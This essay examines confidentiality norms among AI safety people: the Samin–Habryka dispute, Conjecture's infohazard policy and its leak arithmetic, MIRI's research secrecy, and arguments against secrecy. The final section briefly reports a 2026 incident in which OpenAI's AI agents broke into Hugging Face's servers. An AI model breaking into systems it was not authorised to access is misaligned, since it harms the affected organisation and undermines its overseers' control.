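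They also disagree about what Habryka was reserving the right to do. Habryka had sent Samin a hypothetical example in which he mentions the third party's plan to a colleague who is worried about newcomers to the field, and the two decide to get on with a critical write-up of somebody there. Samin concluded that Habryka would harm the third party if he got the chance. Habryka repeatedly denied this and said he was only declining to promise never to do anything that hurt it. A commenter pointed out that these are different claims, since one case where Habryka would share the information doesn't mean he always would. Samin replied that in the example the harm was the reason for sharing, not a side effect. Habryka says he has treated the information as sensitive and done nothing with it that Samin would object to. Samin agrees that, as far as he knows, no opportunity to use it against the third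 party came up, but says Habryka had already told some people.

Samin had taken his standard partly from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky in which even enemies can safely tell each other things. Habryka hadn't read it. People in their circle had been writing about secrecy for years but didn't share a default. Vaniver, a commenter who had read *planecrash*, thought an arrangement like the one in the story needs agreement beforehand and that people should rarely agree to it, because information you can't use against a rival is worth less to you. Another commenter had accepted terms like Samin's after the fact only twice, both times for good friends. But a board member of a French AI safety centre found the request unsurprising and would have read it as asking for a reasonable effort.

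As both men describe the case, Habryka had no duty to accept the terms, since he had agreed to nothing and they were unusually broad. If his first reply had clearly offered the weaker promise he later described, they might have avoided much of the quarrel. Samin later added to his post that people with unusual norms should announce them before others confide in them, whereas Habryka expects the person who wants special terms to ask. Arnold's habit of interrupting would have worked under either view, because either person can raise the terms as long as one of them does.

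On the day the post appeared, Habryka told Samin that a post about the downsides of keeping secrets could have been great, and cited *Can you keep this confidential?* as an example of what he and his colleagues had already written on the subject. But Arnold's post doesn't discuss promises about how the listener will use the information, and his *Parameters of Privacy* mentions them only in passing, when it describes people who want to "retain ownership" of what they share. Arnold's list of terms should include what the listener may do with the information.

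### A second person who knows

Habryka resists secrecy more than Arnold does. He believes that limits on the flow of information caused most of the major failures around him in recent years, though he doesn't list them in the thread. His published advice to his staff is to push back whenever an outside organisation asks them to treat something sensitively, unless they can see a good reason for it. He thinks outsiders make such requests routinely and as if they imposed no burden. He tells staff who are asked to keep a secret to request that at least two colleagues be allowed to share it. If the outsider refuses, accepting the secret can still be right, but he wants staff to treat it as a burden.

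This turns Arnold's confidant into a rule, but it also adds a person who might leak. If each of two people independently had a 26% chance of revealing the secret, the rate Salerno and Slepian found for confided secrets, the chance that at least one did would be about 45%. The real increase could be smaller, because two colleagues who can talk to each other may feel less need to tell anyone else. In return, the person holding the secret has someone who can tell them that a story sounds wrong, which Arnold lacked with Dave.

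Samin shares some of Habryka's suspicion of secrecy. He supports whistleblowing and thinks people should hear about those who behave badly. But he distinguishes secrets that hide wrongdoing from secrets that protect plans others could damage if they knew about them in advance, and he puts the third party's plans in the second group. Arnold's escape clause makes a similar distinction, since it applies only to manipulation and harm. If Arnold had accepted Samin's terms with that clause, he would have had to keep to them unless he came to think the third party was manipulating and harming people.

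A listener has to agree to confidentiality before knowing which kind of secret is coming, and may disagree with the speaker about which kind it is even after hearing it. Samin thought he was passing on a harmless plan for a shared cause, but Habryka thought it would be bad for the third party to gain power, so he saw the plan itself as a reason for concern.

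## Confidentiality about dangerous ideas in AI strategy

Samin and Habryka were arguing over plans that belonged to someone. In his first sequel, Arnold calls this view of privacy "ownership". The person who shares information keeps control of it, and the listener uses it only in ways that person would approve of. His examples are a social security number and someone's private feelings. A listener can pass the information on if they are confident that the owner wouldn't mind and the next person accepts the same terms.

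Arnold's other frame is caution. He imagines a physicist who has worked out how to build a nuclear reactor. The physicist wants to educate people and doesn't care about owning the idea, but wants to know whether a listener will misuse it or tell somebody who might. Caution also applies to facts that mislead when they are incomplete. If someone overhears one friend insulting another while the two act out an improvised scene, repeating the insult without mentioning the scene would spread a falsehood, so being careful means including that context.

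Infohazards call for caution because the harm they do doesn't depend on who owns them. Releasing a listener from a promise doesn't make a dangerous idea safe, even if the owner does it, and the person who shared the idea may have misjudged it. Someone who works out the same idea alone can do just as much damage without having promised anything.

A listener needs to do more than keep quiet. Arnold's list of skills includes judging when it might be harmful for somebody to know something, and who else is safe to tell. He says the second judgment depends on the subject, since you might trust someone with reactor designs but not with personal news that people could misread. If an idea might harm whoever thinks about it, the listener also has to be able to think it through safely. Arnold says this takes many smaller skills, which vary with the idea, but he doesn't describe them.

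Arnold's default of trying to keep a secret's R0 below one also fits dangerous ideas poorly, because such an idea only has to reach one person who is able and willing to use it.

### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to turn this kind of judgement into rules. It had published its internal infohazard policy by late August 2022, when another LessWrong post linked to it. The policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Conjecture expected its safety research to produce such information by accident.

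Some of its examples are obvious, such as code that trains networks faster. But staff also had to hide Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else had already published, because that interest might draw attention to the technique. Conjecture didn't own the technique, so this rule makes sense only as a precaution.

Every project at Conjecture was secret, private or public. Staff could discuss secret projects only with named individuals, private ones only with named groups, and public ones with anybody. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and anything they could mention more widely. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, served as "infohazard coordinator", who knew about all of these projects and settled doubtful cases. Staff were to start a new project as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable. Making it private later required the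 agreement of Leahy and every project member. Making a private project public required their agreement and that of a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

Conjecture considered the case of an employee having coffee with a researcher who has a superb idea related to the employee's secret project. The two may never get another chance to talk, but the employee can only listen and can't discuss the project, because adding someone to the list of people who may know about it is supposed to take time. Employees asked at a conference what they were working on could name the public projects and add that there were others they didn't discuss, even if they weren't on any secret project. This is close to a Glomar response. Yet Conjecture also advised staff to avoid implying that infohazards existed, while being open about the policy if somebody asked directly, and an employee with a real secret might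 struggle to do both.

Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone who leaked intentionally, including senior leaders. It promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, particularly in the first few months, and encouraged staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he had decided. Lenience should make it easier to keep the count of leaks that Arnold found missing, because people who expect to lose their jobs over a slip have good reason not to mention it.

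### The arithmetic of thirty people

Conjecture justified its lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99 to the 30th power, or 74%. The table adds a group of five, which isn't in the policy, to show the effect of a shorter list.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 5 do | All 30 do |
| --- | --- | --- |
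| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. The lower two rows support this well enough, but at 99% the secrets would probably stay secret. The percentages in the left-hand column are also hypothetical, because Conjecture hadn't measured anybody.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one person's lapses are independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful among colleagues. Low morale might make the whole office careless at once, or one leak might make others feel that the secret was already out. Leaks would then cluster, and the chance of having none would be higher than the table shows. If 30 people who are each 95% reliable all succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 95%. Lapses could also overlap less often than they would by chance, which would lower it. But with 30 people who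 are each 99% reliable, it can't fall below 70%, because the chance of any leak is at most the sum of their 1% risks, or 30%. However the lapses are related, adding people never makes a secret safer if each person's reliability stays the same.

### Did Conjecture check its people?

Conjecture only partly met Arnold's demand that organisations check whether their employees can keep confidences. It asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy, so they knew what they were agreeing to. It also distrusted people's accounts of their own discretion, reasoning that most people can't predict how they would behave in a situation they haven't faced. By default it preferred not to employ people who struggle to keep secrets, but it admitted that it couldn't be perfectly selective, and it didn't describe any way to test whether someone can keep a secret.

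Conjecture tried instead to depend less on each person. It kept the lists short and named circumstances that make leaks more likely, such as a secret that must be kept for a long time or one that a person's trusted friends don't know. As one remedy, it considered letting in a "trusted emotional support person" who would know a project's outline but not its details, much like Arnold's confidant. This approach is sensible because a person's record can prove so little. For a 95% chance that none of 30 people leaks, each would have to be about 99.8% reliable (again assuming independence), and no realistic test could establish that.

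Readers of the policy worried more about speed and isolation. A commenter from Lightcone thought that decisions by consensus and outside approval would take months. The commenter also pointed out that if only Leahy knew every secret, he would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that a second person should know them all. Another commenter came nearest to treating confidentiality as a skill, proposing that staff rehearse approved statements about what they could disclose so that they could practise when little was at stake.

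Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. One reader asked for a report after six months, while noting that secrecy might make it hard to write. The company's November 2022 retrospective still linked to the policy, but the link doesn't show that the reviews took place or that staff followed the rules.

### Testing for the skill

Arnold pressed the point about checking people in May 2022, in the comments on Yudkowsky's (2022) *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which describes what a trustworthy AGI project would need. Two of its six requirements concern secrecy. "Closure" is the ability to keep code and ideas inside the project, and "opsec" (operational security) is the ability to stop outsiders from stealing them. For adequate opsec, Yudkowsky wanted every member to undergo screening similar to that for a government security clearance.

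Arnold asked what such screening involves. In a follow-up comment linking to *Can you keep this confidential?*, he explained that neither section had much on how to teach or vet "the skill of confidentiality", and he wondered whether clearances covered it. He was using his post to point out a gap in the plan, because a project could keep out spies and still employ people who reveal secrets through carelessness.

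A commenter called lc replied that clearances wouldn't help much with this, because they mainly filter out likely deliberate spies by looking for people who seek thrills, take risks or break rules. But lc thought that governments had taught confidentiality passably for decades, and suggested a way to test whether people keep it. Management would offer Paul in section A a bonus for getting someone in section B to tell him something that should stay in section B. The best result would be that section B reports his suspicious questions. If he fails and nobody reports him, the result is mediocre, and if somebody tells him, the project has found a leak.

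This improves on Pace's idea of testing friends with small secrets, because Paul's employer sees every attempt and the information can be important enough for people to take seriously. But the test measures resistance to a colleague who is fishing for information, and someone who passes could still blurt something out at a party. Arnold replied that he didn't have a strong sense that the problem was very hard, but that an organisation had to actually try to solve it.

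### Research that stays inside by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, had already adopted a broader kind of secrecy. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

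Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, feared that research into controlling AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and thought it very hard to tell in advance which research would. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces a number with an upper and a lower bound, which keeps track of a computer's rounding errors. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development of the programs that can. If MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take years to find out which kind they were.

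Soares also argued that secrecy helps researchers think. MIRI's researchers, including Soares, reported flinching away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The policy let them discuss an idea with a colleague before judging whether it was safe to publish. This partly answers Arnold's question about how to think about an infohazard safely, at least where the danger lies in its spreading. The evidence is self-reported, and Soares did not compare the researchers' output with and without the policy.

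He expected confidentiality to cause MIRI substantial problems. Recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, and keeping things private would itself take effort. He thought MIRI would probably face most of these problems in full.

The secrecy also caused problems for people inside MIRI. A former researcher later objected to a rule that researchers shouldn't ask each other what they were working on. The researcher argued that the rule only concealed who had a secret project, so MIRI could have let people say that they had one without saying which, as Conjecture later did. One commenter replied that such rules are routine in military and intelligence work. Another had the impression that many researchers liked the rule, because saying nothing is easier than keeping track of what you may say. The former researcher answered that the rule had been compulsory.

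In 2023 Arnold wrote that he had heard MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing for some people in important ways", but he gave no details. He was otherwise defending Soares and Yudkowsky. He thought they could reasonably ask close collaborators to accept confidentiality, and that anyone who doubted it was worthwhile could decline to work with them.

Soares replied with a correction about one group he had worked with. He had agreed with a researcher named Vivek that the other team members owed their confidentiality to Vivek and his judgement, not to Soares. Soares said he had tried to tell the whole team this several times, but that perhaps the message hadn't got through. Arnold's advice might not have prevented this, because Soares did discuss the terms, but they also bound people who may not have understood them. When a promise covers a whole team, somebody needs to ask each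 member what they think they have agreed to.

By 2022 MIRI had become somewhat more open again. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, commented on Yudkowsky's document that MIRI was pushing to share more of its thinking. He said it had become less sure of the best path and now believed that more candid conversation in the wider community would help. He was talking mainly about MIRI's views on strategy, so his comment doesn't show that MIRI regretted keeping technical results private.

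### Whom secrecy slows down

The most detailed case against this kind of secrecy is a comment under Pace's review of Garrabrant's post on the Chatham House Rule. The commenter, who had spent much of their career around people who try to keep secrets, thought that those who worry about AI romanticized what secrecy could do for them.

According to the commenter, once more than two or three people know something interesting, secrecy only affects how fast it spreads. An idea may also go unnoticed for years, then spread quickly once someone sees what it implies or it reaches a community that cares about it. Other people may discover it independently, which often gets easier as general knowledge improves. If that is right, an average like R0 is a poor guide to how an important idea spreads, because so much depends on a few unpredictable jumps.

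The commenter also argued that secrecy slows a safety group's allies more than its rivals. The allies are scattered over many small organisations, so an idea reaches them through rumour, and everybody worries about what they can tell whom. MIRI can't solve this by telling those who need to know, because it doesn't know who they all are. A large company or government agency that gets hold of the idea can tell all its staff, perhaps in an internal newsletter, and is better at keeping whatever it develops next from outsiders. Small groups can take up new ideas and change course quickly, and the commenter thought that secrecy would cost them this advantage.

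Someone replied that Apple keeps its products secret without seeming to slow itself down. The commenter answered that Apple has clear boundaries, effective enforcement and secrets that last two or three years at most. A Google employee who stole an Apple secret could hardly announce it at work, but someone who stole an idea that could endanger the world would have little to fear from MIRI.

The same person agreed that a determined government could probably get what it wanted, but argued that many excellent researchers don't work for governments, so withholding an idea from them would still slow dangerous work considerably. The example was OpenAI, which had recently withheld the full version of a language model. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had published its methods and withheld only the trained network, which couldn't have slowed other researchers much. This objection applies only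 to the example, since an organisation could withhold its methods as well.

The commenter bases the claim that allies suffer more on experience in other fields, and gives no case of an AI safety group being set back this way. Soares had already partly answered the claim. Hardly anyone outside MIRI was using its early, half-formed ideas, so keeping them private did its allies little harm. But publishing them would have helped its rivals little too. Secrecy would matter more once the ideas were good enough to use, which is also when allies would gain the most from them.

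One of the commenter's footnotes challenges Arnold's whole approach. The commenter considers people who mostly don't belong to the same organisation "95 percent of the way to fully hosed" if they have to make complicated decisions about what to share, or think hard about what they have promised. Arnold's conversations about terms require individuals to make these decisions. The conversations may work for two people with one secret, but a loose community with hundreds of secrets would need a great many of them. Written rules like Conjecture's relieve individuals of some of these decisions, but only inside one organisation.

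### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the three had disclosed. Outsiders can't tell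 whether the researchers broke clear terms or reasonably understood them differently without knowing what was disclosed and how the policies were worded.

Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic had information to protect that nobody could own. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies restricted access to the research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. They announced that the weaknesses exist because everyone who relies on the affected systems needs to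 replace them. The commenter under Pace's review had warned that in computer security, telling people to protect something without explaining the flaw works for perhaps a couple of weeks before others find it. The companies need longer than that, since they expect to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027. Two laboratories have already found such weaknesses independently, and the companies acknowledge in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research.
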